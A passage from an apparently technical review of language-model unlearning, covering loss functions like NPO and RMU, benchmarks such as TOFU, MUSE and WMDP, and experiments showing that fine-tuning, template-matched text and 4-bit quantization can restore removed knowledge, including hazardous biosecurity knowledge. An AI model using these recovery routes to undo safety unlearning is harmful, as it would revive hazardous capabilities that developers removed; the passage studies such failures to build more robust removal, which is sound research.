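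$$\ell_{SimNPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + p^{\beta/|y|}\right),$$

and its gradient is again $\nabla_\theta \log p$ times a weight, now $\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2p^{\beta/|y|}}{1 + p^{\beta/|y|}}$. Since $p^{1/|y|}$ is the average probability per token, the weight depends on how well the model still remembers the answer, whatever the original model did. Short answers get more weight, which matters because NPO had matched the retrained model less closely on the shorter half of the TOFU answers than on the longer half. As $\beta$ goes to 0, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each example divided by its length.

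### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the answer probabilities out of the loss and changes the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* is one of the papers that contrast it with NPO in these terms. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the loss as

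$$L_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_F\,\lVert h(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_R\,\lVert h(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $h(x)$ is the current model's activation at a chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of $x$, and $h_0(x)$ is the original model's. The vector $u$ is a random direction, drawn once and then fixed, and $c$ sets how far along it to push. The retain term holds other activations in place. If the push succeeds, every text in the forget set looks almost the same to the later layers, so their output carries little information about the question. Dang and colleagues show that this should lower the model's confidence and lead to wrong or nonsensical answers. They also found that the push fails when the activations are already longer than $c$, which makes RMU weaker in the middle and late layers unless $c$ is scaled to match.

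Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tested a predecessor called CUT, which pushes activations along the difference between prompts describing a novice and an expert. They needed to update only three adjacent layers, so all the later layers kept their original weights. Accuracy fell from 65.5 to 29.3 percent on biosecurity questions, but only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent on a test of general knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the activations recovered the right answers only slightly more often than chance, so CUT did more than make the model refuse. But the model also lost much of its introductory virology, which they had wanted to keep.

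### What the losses leave unbounded

The retrained model does not minimise any of these losses. Suppose it gives the patient's drug a probability of 2 percent without having been trained on the patient's record. The gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO forget losses are all lower at 0.02 percent than at 2 percent, so a good optimiser will push the probability below the retrained model's value. How close the final model is to the retrained one depends on when training stops and how strongly the retain term counteracts the forget loss. With RMU, there is no reason to expect the retrained model's activations to lie near the random target vector.

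A low loss also doesn't determine most of the model's behaviour, because for each forget example, NPO lowers the probability of one exact string. If the clinic's model originally answered "She takes metformin" 90 percent of the time, NPO could cut that to 0.01 percent while the probability moved to "Her medication is metformin". The loss would fall, but the model would still name the drug nearly every time. Yu and colleagues found that the lost probability sometimes moved to paraphrases of the response they were removing.

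A heuristic loss constrains only a few averages, and even a perfect value for them guarantees nothing about paraphrases, other layers, or the model after fine-tuning or quantization. A certified bound covers all of these cases because it applies to every possible test.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measured how much 12 unlearning methods changed the sensitivity of a model's loss to individual weights, and found that methods with similar forgetting scores could make very different changes. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RMU shifted this sensitivity by 7.1 percent on hazardous text, 6.0 percent on harmless text from the same fields and 0.2 percent on general text. The model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts a text, rose about 10,000-fold on the hazardous text and 100-fold on the harmless text from the same fields. A model that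 had never read the hazardous papers would be unlikely to show such increases, because it would still know ordinary scientific English.

### What the benchmarks measure

A common score is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer appears, in the same order, in the model's answer. Papers often treat a lower score on the forget set as better unlearning, but a model that never saw the data can score well above zero. Maini and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on the TOFU questions before fine-tuning on the invented authors and 0.98 afterward. One reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model that guesses Romance in the same sentence gets the fact wrong but matches eight of the ten words, for a score of 0.8. A model that answers "I don't know" scores zero, so treating lower scores as better rewards refusal, which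 Yoon and colleagues object to.

TOFU's own main score avoids this problem by including a retrained model, which is affordable because the authors enter only in a short fine-tuning stage. For each forget-set question it computes a truth ratio,

$$R_{truth} = \frac{\text{average of } P(a' \mid x)^{1/|a'|} \text{ over wrong answers } a'}{P(\tilde{a} \mid x)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}},$$

where $\tilde{a}$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, so moving probability to a paraphrase no longer escapes notice. A statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) then compares the distribution of truth ratios in the unlearned model with that in the retrained one. The resulting p-value is called forget quality. A value near 1 means the test found no difference, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

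A high p-value shows only that one test failed to detect a difference, and the test's power depends on the size of the forget set. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates forget quality, the test's p-value, as $2e^{-nK^2}$, where $n$ is the number of questions and $K$ is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. With $K = 0.2$, forget quality is about 0.40 on the 40 questions of the 2-author task, an easy pass, but about 0.0000002 on the 400 questions of the 20-author task, a clear failure. The test also compares the ratios without matching them by question. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) shows that the result changes considerably if the original wording of the answer replaces the paraphrase.

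Fan and colleagues' results on the 10-author task show that a model can have good forget quality and still differ greatly from a retrained model. NPO's forget quality was 0.79 and SimNPO's was 0.99, against about $10^{-9}$ for gradient ascent. But on questions about the authors it was supposed to remember, the NPO model's ROUGE-L score was 0.47, compared with 0.97 for the retrained model. Suppose $T$ is the set of models that score below 0.7 on those questions. If these averages are typical, nearly every NPO model is in $T$ and hardly any retrained model is, so an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ bound relative to retraining would need $\delta$ close to 1. TOFU's overall utility score fell only from 0.62 to 0.57, because it combines nine measurements and only three concern the retained authors.

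MUSE also includes a retrained model, but uses it less consistently. Lee and colleagues test the removal of BBC news articles and of the Harry Potter books against six criteria: verbatim copying, factual knowledge, traces of membership in the training data, preserved usefulness, large forget sets and repeated requests. For membership, an attacker tries to tell forgotten articles from articles the model never saw, and a score called PrivLeak compares the attacker's success with success against the retrained model. Zero is ideal, a large negative value means too little forgetting, and a large positive value means too much. For copying and knowledge, MUSE uses ROUGE scores and treats lower as better. Fan and colleagues report these results for the news articles, with ROUGE scores multiplied by 100:

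| Model | Copying of forgotten articles | Knowledge of forgotten articles | PrivLeak | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3 | 62.9 | −98.7 | 54.3 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0 | 53.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.9 | 31.3 | 108.1 | 28.2 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 108.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 72.9 | 39.7 |

Gradient ascent gets perfect scores for copying and knowledge because the model no longer answers anything. After NPO, the model copies far less text than the retrained model but answers far more questions about it. Gradient difference comes within about two points of the retrained model on knowledge, but its PrivLeak score shows that an attacker can separate the forgotten articles from unseen ones almost perfectly, because the model now assigns the forgotten articles abnormally low probability.

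TOFU includes a retrained model for comparison, but Yoon and colleagues cite later papers that run the benchmark without one and count a failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting.

RWKU and WMDP have no retrained model for comparison. RWKU tests whether a model still reveals real-world knowledge, using fill-in-the-blank prompts, direct questions, membership attacks and adversarial prompts. Yoon and colleagues regard it as a test of how robustly a method suppresses knowledge. That description is fair, because RWKU compares the model only with the same model before unlearning.

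The current version of WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, according to *TULIP* (2026): 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so the goal is accuracy near 25 percent with little loss of general knowledge. For biosecurity, the forget set consists of research papers that Li and colleagues chose as examples of hazardous material. A score at chance is good evidence that the model can't use its knowledge to answer questions in this format, but it doesn't show how a model trained without those papers would have answered.

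## What happens when heuristically unlearned models are fine-tuned or quantized?

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) ran relearning experiments that included the retrained model such tests need for comparison. They used several methods to make 1-billion-parameter Llama models forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of the invented authors the models had learned from TOFU. They then fine-tuned every model, including the retrained one, for one pass over the same text.

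They measured memory with an extraction score, which papers call extraction strength. For a question $x$ whose training answer $y$ has $|y|$ tokens, let $k$ be the smallest number of opening tokens someone must supply before the model completes the rest of the answer exactly, always choosing its most probable next token. The score is

$$ES = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|},$$

averaged over the questions. Take the answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction" and count each of its ten words as a token. A model that needs only the name scores 0.8. A model that has never heard of her may still follow "Historical" with "Fiction" and score 0.1, which is why a retrained model doesn't score zero.

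These are the scores before and after one pass over three kinds of text, averaged over the three forget-set sizes:

| Model | Before | After retain set | After forget set | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| Gradient difference | 0.123 | 0.256 | 0.264 | 0.441 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
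| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |

Fine-tuning on both sets, which include the forgotten answers, raised the retrained model's score only from 0.064 to 0.071. A model of this size evidently learns very little about new authors from one pass. The unlearned models gained between 0.2 and 0.6 from the same fine-tuning, so most of what they regained must already have been in their weights.

Fine-tuning on the retain set alone is closer to what the clinic would do with its model, because that text never mentions the forgotten authors. It left the retrained model at 0.063 and raised NPO to 0.215, gradient ascent to 0.284 and RMU to 0.412. For gradient ascent, training on the retained text restored more than training on the forgotten answers did. This is partly because the retain set is much larger. The results for the largest forget set also suggest that repairing the model's general ability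 to answer questions made the forgotten answers accessible again, much as reopening the gate $g$ released the memory $u$ in the invented clinic example. Gradient ascent on 20 authors had damaged that ability, leaving the model with a usefulness score of 0.000 and an extraction score of 0.033. One pass over the other authors restored its usefulness to 0.596, about the same as the retrained model's, and raised its extraction score to 0.392, compared with 0.059 for the retrained model.

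Post-processing can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so if the fine-tuned models are easy to distinguish, the models they came from were too. Let $T$ be the set of models that score above 0.2 after one pass over the retain set. If the runs with 20 forgotten authors are typical, $T$ contains nearly every gradient ascent model and hardly any retrained model. A certified bound relative to retraining would then need $\delta$ close to 1, even though the gradient ascent model had a lower extraction score than the retrained model before fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues used a single random seed, so "typical" is an assumption, but the results were similar for a 3-billion-parameter model, with scores of 0.433 for gradient ascent and 0.064 for retraining.

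### Cases with little recovery

The averages include some runs in which fine-tuning on the retained text recovered nothing. With only two authors to forget, the score went from 0.187 to 0.185 for gradient ascent and from 0.181 to 0.148 for NPO. Both models were still fully useful, so fine-tuning had little to repair. They had also forgotten less to begin with, since their scores were well above the retrained model's 0.069.

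The larger model is a more serious exception. After 20 authors were unlearned, fine-tuning on retained text raised the NPO version's score only from 0.057 to 0.085 and the RMU version's from 0.034 to 0.058, while the retrained model stayed at 0.064. An evaluator who ran only this test would have passed both unlearned versions. When the fine-tuning text also included the forgotten answers, NPO reached 0.396 and RMU 0.810, compared with 0.075 for the retrained model. The retain set makes up nine tenths of the combined text, so the longer training run can't explain much of that difference.

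More training narrows the gap because the retrained model also learns the answers. In a further experiment on the smaller model, the retrained version scored 0.365 after ten passes over both sets, while NPO scored 0.820 and RMU 0.999. Without the retrained model for comparison, a reader might attribute all of NPO's score to knowledge that survived unlearning. Chen and colleagues also found training settings under which no model regained anything, and others that damaged every model, including the retrained one. Failure to recover knowledge is therefore weak evidence that it was removed, unless the same fine-tuning restores it in some other model.

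*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) reports the most favourable results for heuristic methods. The paper takes a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that has unlearned 10 TOFU authors, fine-tunes it on half of them, and measures extraction for the other half. Extraction rose from 0.060 to 0.070 for the retrained model and from 0.071 to 0.076 for NPO, so the two were almost the same. It rose from 0.029 to 0.085 for gradient ascent and from 0.048 to 0.111 for gradient difference. These increases are larger than the retrained model's but far smaller than those in Chen's experiments.

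NPO did well under this test, but the test had little power to detect hidden knowledge that remained in the model. The same fine-tuning cut the original model's score on the other half from 0.684 to 0.316, even though that model had never unlearned anything. Training on a few authors made it forget the rest, and that loss would offset any recovery in the unlearned models.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned the models on a random tenth of the forget set. The retrained model's extraction score stayed low throughout, while RMU's rebounded sharply. NPO ended with the lowest score of the unlearned models. NPO also regained less than RMU in Chen's averages, so the ranking of these two methods seems fairly stable, although the size of the effect varies.

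Hazardous knowledge is harder to assess because WMDP has no retrained model to compare against. Ataee and Triantafillou fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after each of several methods, and RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions. Some other models regained little, but they had already lost their general abilities. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on the cybersecurity questions with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on harmless text raised RMU's accuracy from 27.0 to 42.4 percent, close to the original model's 44.6. Gradient ascent and NPO stayed at chance, near 25 percent, but they were also at chance on a test of general knowledge, so they aren't good examples of lasting removal.

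### Which harmless text brings knowledge back

Benign relearning is the return of removed knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless text. Hu and colleagues drew attention to it in 2024. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hu's group had a model unlearn a passage from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then fine-tuned it on machine-written descriptions of the characters. The descriptions contained generic facts such as Harry's birthday but not the passage, yet the model reproduced the passage. Also in 2024, Deeb and Roger found that fine-tuning on subjects such as chemistry could undo the unlearning of business questions.

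The chemistry result is hard to explain by topic, but BLUR, a later benchmark, concluded that topic determined how much knowledge returned. It grouped fine-tuning texts into sets by how closely they related to the forgotten material, and the closest texts restored the most. Yoon, Hong and colleagues found two problems with that comparison. The sets had different sizes, so one pass over a larger set meant more updates to the model. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. When they trained on every set for the same number of steps and compared the highest recovery reached, the advantage of related text mostly disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

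Their alternative explanation is sentence form. To test it, they used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned 10 TOFU authors, and asked it for those authors' full names. One of the forgotten questions asks for the name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date, and the answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. They compared two sets of fine-tuning text:

- The topical set asked other things about the forgotten authors, such as "In which city and country was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti born?"
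- The syntactic set asked for full names in the same wording as the forgotten questions, but about authors the model was meant to remember, such as one born in Taipei.

Similarity of form was measured by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. The syntactic set averaged 0.45 and the topical set 0.23.

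The syntactic set restored more names than the topical set under all three unlearning methods tested, including gradient ascent and NPO. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the syntactic set brought names back within a few updates, while the topical set restored none even with long fine-tuning. This is striking because the topical set contains the missing name and the birthplace, and the syntactic set contains neither. The names also serve as a control, because the test counts only an exact full name, and a model that had never seen this invented one could hardly produce it after reading about a writer from Taipei.

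Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that text with the same form as the forgotten text produces similar activations and gradients in the unlearned model. Fine-tuning on it therefore moves the weights in nearly the same direction as fine-tuning on the forgotten answers would. This is likely because gradient ascent lowers the probability of the entire answer, including stock phrases such as "The author's full name is". Fine-tuning on answers about other authors makes the phrase likely again, and the model can then follow it with the forgotten name.

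The clinic's notes next year will concern other patients, but they will follow the same template as the notes it tried to remove. If sentence form matters more than topic, the clinic's most ordinary fine-tuning data is also the most likely to bring back the patient's details.

### How rounding can undo unlearning

Quantization needs no training text, and developers often apply it without considering unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that quantization can restore removed knowledge.

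A simple scheme with $N$ bits replaces each weight $w$ by the nearest multiple of a step

$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where the maximum runs over a group of weights. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. With 4 bits, the step is $0.8/8 = 0.1$. If a weight was 0.32 in the original model and unlearning moved it to 0.34, both values become 0.3. When this happens to most of the weights, rounding the unlearned model produces almost the same model as rounding the original, and the rounded original still knows most of what it knew.

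With 8 bits, the step is $0.8/128 = 0.00625$. The same two weights become 0.31875 and 0.3375, so the change survives.

A weight change can survive quantization even if it is smaller than a whole step, so the condition given by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, that it must exceed one, is too strict. With a step of 0.1, a weight that moves from 0.34 to 0.36 crosses the midpoint and rounds to 0.4 instead of 0.3. If the weights are spread evenly across the grid, a shift of 0.02 changes the rounded value of about one weight in five. But unlearning usually makes small changes, because engineers want to keep the rest of the model intact. The MUSE benchmark used a peak learning rate of 0.00001, one thirtieth of the rate used to train Llama 3 8B. Retain terms limit the changes further, as do NPO's updates, which shrink as unlearning proceeds.

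The experiments covered the two MUSE tasks, BBC news and the Harry Potter novels, and included a retrained model at both precisions. These are the scores for verbatim copying of the novels, where the "KL" term is a penalty that keeps the model's predictions on retained text close to the original model's:

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 13.6 |
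| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| NPO with KL term | 12.4 | 70.9 |

Rounding to 4 bits barely affected the retrained model, but three of the unlearned models went from copying less than the retrained model to copying about five times as much. Gradient ascent alone regained nothing, but it had lost all knowledge of the retained material even before rounding. Rounding to 8 bits changed little for any method. Two 4-bit schemes that use sample text to reduce rounding errors gave nearly the same results as simple rounding on the news task.

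Overall, methods with a retain term kept 21 percent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 percent after 4-bit rounding. The effect is large, but the baseline should be a model that never saw the forgotten text rather than zero. On questions about the forgotten news articles, the rounded original model scored 54.4, and the rounded model retrained without those articles scored 36.0, about two thirds as much. The unlearned models with a retain term scored between 50.1 and 53.7, much closer to the original than to the retrained model, but less of their score came from the forget set than 83 percent suggests.

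### Rounding with adapters

Many engineers no longer update all the weights when they fine-tune a model. With low-rank adaptation, they freeze a weight matrix $W_0$ and learn a small correction to it, called an adapter. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the standard form,

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W_0$. The correction can stay separate, or someone can add it into $W_0$ to get an ordinary model. This choice affects what gets rounded.

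In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) trained adapters to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget 40 authors in the TOFU benchmark, covered by 400 questions and answers. The adapters held 0.3 percent of the model's parameters. When Khan and Sohel simulated rounding the adapters to 4 bits, accuracy on the forget set rose from 0.028 to 0.262 for adapters trained with gradient ascent and from 0.008 to 0.151 for those trained with gradient difference. Accuracy on the retain set hardly changed.

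The follow-up then merged the adapters into the model and quantized it with real 4-bit software, and the recovery disappeared. Gradient ascent fell from 0.070 to 0.014 and gradient difference from 0.043 to 0.003. Real 8-bit rounding, which had been harmless in the 2024 experiments, raised gradient ascent from 0.070 to 0.110. These results narrow the earlier finding by showing that whether rounding restores knowledge depends on the number format and on whether the adapter has been merged into the model.

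The simulated result also calls for some caution, because in the 8-bit version every model scored exactly zero on the forget set, including several that had never forgotten it. Finer rounding shouldn't have that effect. The experiments also don't include a retrained model, so they don't show what accuracy a model trained without the forget set would achieve. It may be well above 0.028, in which case part of the rise to 0.262 is a return to normal.

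### A model that only fine-tuning restored

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, report a case in which rounding failed completely. They used gradient ascent to process 100 deletion requests in a row on Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion parameters. The forget set consisted of scientific abstracts and computer code. Accuracy on it fell from 78.9 percent to zero, and they then tried several ways to bring it back:

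| Change to the unlearned model | Accuracy on the forget set (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
| 4-bit rounding | 0.00 |
| Five forgotten examples in the prompt | 0.01 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.03 |
| A prompt meant to bypass safeguards | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning | 78.21 |

Fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set was enough to reach 67 percent, although an engineer who tested only rounding and prompts would have concluded that the data was gone. Fine-tuning on other text took more data. In an amount equal to the forget set, retained text restored 76 percent and unrelated text restored 66 percent, but a tenth of that amount restored practically nothing.

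These figures show that the model was easy to repair, but they are weaker evidence that specific memories survived, because the comparison is with the original model, not a retrained one. For abstracts and code, accuracy presumably means the share of tokens predicted correctly, and a model that had never seen these texts would still predict many of them. Part of the recovery is probably a return of ordinary skill with English and code. Fine-tuning on the forget set can also teach the model something new. In one series of runs, NPO with a retain term ended at 83.8 percent, above the original model's 78.9 percent. Chen's experiments separate these effects from surviving memories because their retrained model had the same general skills and got the same training.

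Stronger unlearning did prevent recovery, but it also damaged the model beyond repair. This happened when the learning rate was at least five times that of the most damaging reversible runs reported alongside these for 100 requests. At the highest setting, fine-tuning raised accuracy to only 2.1 percent on the forget set and 1.8 percent on the retain set.

One combination of methods, which changed only selected weights, came closer to lasting and targeted removal. It cut accuracy on the forget set to 27.8 percent, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised this only to 31.5. After this fine-tuning, accuracy on the retain set was 53.5 percent, down from 65.5 in the original model. Xu, Yue and colleagues call the result "seemingly irreversible". The word "seemingly" is appropriate because they fine-tuned this model only on retained or unrelated text, not on any of the forget set.

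### What decides which change works

Rounding restores knowledge when unlearning has changed the weights only slightly compared with the spacing of the rounding grid. This explains why Zhang and Wang's group saw the most knowledge return with methods that have a retain term, and why rounding did not undo 100 rounds of gradient ascent on Yi-6B. Xu and Yue's group found that the distance between the model's internal activations and the original's, averaged over layers, was 31.7 after unlearning, 32.2 after rounding and 1.0 after fine-tuning. Rewording the prompt barely reduced the distance. Rewording doesn't change the weights, so it can only help if the unlearned model still responds normally to some form of the question, and this model no longer responded normally to anything.

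Fine-tuning depends on which weights the new text uses. In one layer of a network, output $i$ is $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, where $x_j$ is the activation of input $j$. If $L$ is the fine-tuning loss, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\,x_j.$$

If an input $x_j$ is zero on the fine-tuning text, training on that text can't change the weights attached to it. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why the location of a change matters more than its size. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU spread their changes over weights that the model also uses for retained text, so ordinary fine-tuning can reverse them. A change to weights that respond only to the forgotten material would survive such fine-tuning, but training on text that includes that material could reverse it. The argument applies only to small steps, because longer training also changes the activations.

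It also explains why sentence form matters. Two questions with the same template activate many of the same inputs even if they are about different people, so training on one changes the weights that matter for the other.

The amount and mixture of text also matter, and fine-tuning on two sets together can have a much larger effect than fine-tuning on either alone. Chen and colleagues tested another RMU model, which had unlearned 20 authors and had an initial extraction score of 0.035. It scored 0.039 after one pass over the retain set and 0.038 after one pass over the forget set, both below the retrained model. After one pass over both sets together, it scored 0.461, while the retrained model scored 0.068.

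## Can heuristic unlearning be made to last?

Relearning might be easy only because heuristic methods match the retrained model's outputs so poorly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this by using the retrained model, which is normally unavailable, as the target for unlearning. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. Korean was the forget set, so the English-only model is the retrained model.

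They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages. If the English-only model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the student gives it $s(v)$, the loss at each position is the KL divergence

$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{s(v)}.$$

It is zero only if each token has the same probability under both models, and training brought it close to zero. The bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly, judging by its outputs.

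Lee and Foote's group next fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best Korean score any of them had reached at each point. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same predictions, relearned about as slowly as the English-only model. The same thing happened with a 300-million-parameter model trained to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

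The two students had the same teacher, texts and loss, and ended with nearly the same outputs, but they started from different weights. The bilingual model's weights already encoded Korean, and copying the teacher required only enough change to alter the outputs. In the invented clinic example, closing the gate $g$ is enough, which leaves the memory $u$ in place. Once the outputs match, the gradient is zero and training stops, regardless of what remains in the weights.

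The fresh student is computed from the teacher's predictions, the training texts and independent random numbers, so closeness in outputs carries over to it, as it does to anything computed from those outputs alone. The tuned model also depends on its old weights, and matching outputs doesn't guarantee that those are close. The fresh student's training texts included some Korean, but its targets came from a model that couldn't predict Korean. Its slow relearning suggests that it had learned little Korean from those texts.

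### Distilling an unlearned model

In practice there is no retrained model to copy, so Lee, Foote and colleagues used heuristically unlearned models as teachers. The best teacher came from MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every token the same probability on the forget set. This raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 for a uniform guess over a 256,000-token vocabulary. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

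Fresh students of these teachers relearned much more slowly than the teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as the retrained model. How well a student resisted relearning depended on the quality of its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher had 62 percent accuracy on the retained operations and 6.8 percent on the forgotten ones, compared with 80 and 1.3 percent for the MaxEnt teacher. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning than the MaxEnt teacher's.

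The argument for a fresh student is also weaker here, because the teacher once knew Korean. The teacher's predictions may still carry traces of Korean, and nobody has proved a limit on how much. The experiments show only that any traces were too faint to speed up relearning much.

A developer who already plans to distil a model, perhaps to get a smaller one that is cheaper to run, can unlearn first with very little extra compute. This also takes less labelling than retraining without the capability, which requires someone to find every relevant document in the pretraining data. The unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01 percent of that data. For everyone else, distillation adds a lot of compute, since the fresh students trained for as many steps as the original models.

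### Adding noise to save compute

UNDO (short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) is a cheaper version from the same paper. It starts with the weights $\theta_u$ of a heuristically unlearned model, damages them, and then trains the damaged model to copy the undamaged one. The damaged weights are

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights of the kind normally used to start training. The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old model disappears, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times a random number. With both settings at 1, nothing of the old weights survives and the student is entirely fresh.

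Larger values of $\alpha$ gave more resistance to relearning but required more training to repair the damage. On the language task, $\alpha = 0.2$ slowed relearning noticeably, while the arithmetic task needed at least 0.55. The amount of noise mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise ($\beta = 0$) also worked.

Lee, Foote and colleagues report that the strongest setting matched the resistance of a retrained model with 60 to 80 percent of the compute. But they measure compute in training steps, and each distillation step also has to run the teacher. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, the usual estimate, the teacher adds about a third to each step. The method then needs 80 to 107 percent of the compute used for retraining, and its main benefit is less labelling.

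On a larger model they couldn't afford to repair that much damage. They applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, to remove the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests. These are the scores on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, after repair:

| $\alpha$ | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

The last score is what guessing would give. With $\alpha = 0.25$, UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU harder to reverse, but its trade-off between resistance and general ability was no better than that of other methods designed for robustness. The paper attributes this to the short repair, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015 percent of the amount Gemma-2-2B originally trained on. That is plausible, but running the method at full strength would take far more data. In the two small experiments, repair at $\alpha = 0.6$ took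 about 35 and 20 percent of the pretraining data. The same shares for Gemma-2-2B would be 700 and 400 billion tokens.

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) spreads similar damage over many rounds, mixing the current weights with new random ones each time. If the current weights made up 90 percent of each mix, the original weights would make up about 12 percent after 20 rounds.

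### Training against small changes to the weights

Noise followed by distillation replaces much of the model. A less drastic repair keeps the usual unlearning loss but requires it to stay low when the weights move a little. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, do this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique that other researchers had developed to help models generalise. With $L_f$ as the forget loss and $L_r$ as the retain loss, they solve

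$$\min_\theta \;\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} L_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_r(\theta)\Big].$$

The inner maximum looks for the change $\delta$, of length at most $\rho$, that does most to undo the forgetting. For small changes the loss is nearly linear, so the worst $\delta$ points along the gradient:

$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L_f(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_f(\theta)\rVert}.$$

Substituting this into the loss gives approximately $L_f(\theta) + \rho\lVert\nabla L_f(\theta)\rVert$. The extra term penalises steepness, so training favours parameters where the forget loss is both low and flat. A few steps of fine-tuning then restore less of what was unlearned.

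They tested this on NPO with Zephyr, the 7-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned the unlearned versions on a few examples from the forget set. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, where guessing scores 25 percent:

| Method | Before | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 61 | 63 | 63 | 44 |
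| NPO with SAM | 26 | 30 | 50 | 55 | 41 | 42 |
| NPO with averaged weights | 26 | 31 | 55 | 60 | 57 | 46 |

SAM nearly blocked the weakest attack but lowered the MMLU score by two points. When the attack used 60 examples, SAM still helped, but accuracy had already more than doubled. The setting $\rho$ also needs care, since 0.01 worked, 0.001 added little resistance, and 0.1 interfered with the unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that NPO with SAM matches tamper-resistant training, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and needs much more compute.

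Averaging the weights of several models also flattens the loss. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) found a curve of well-behaved models between two NPO-unlearned models and averaged five models along it, including the two endpoints. The averaged model resisted fine-tuning on Wikipedia text markedly better than ordinary NPO did.

This kind of protection wears off because the formula covers only weight changes of length $\rho$, which at 0.01 is very short. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, ordinary unlearning moved the weights of a 1-billion-parameter model by 0.57 to 0.88. Fine-tuning that moves them a comparable distance goes far beyond the region SAM covers. The loss may well stay flat for some way outside that region, but the training objective doesn't require it to.

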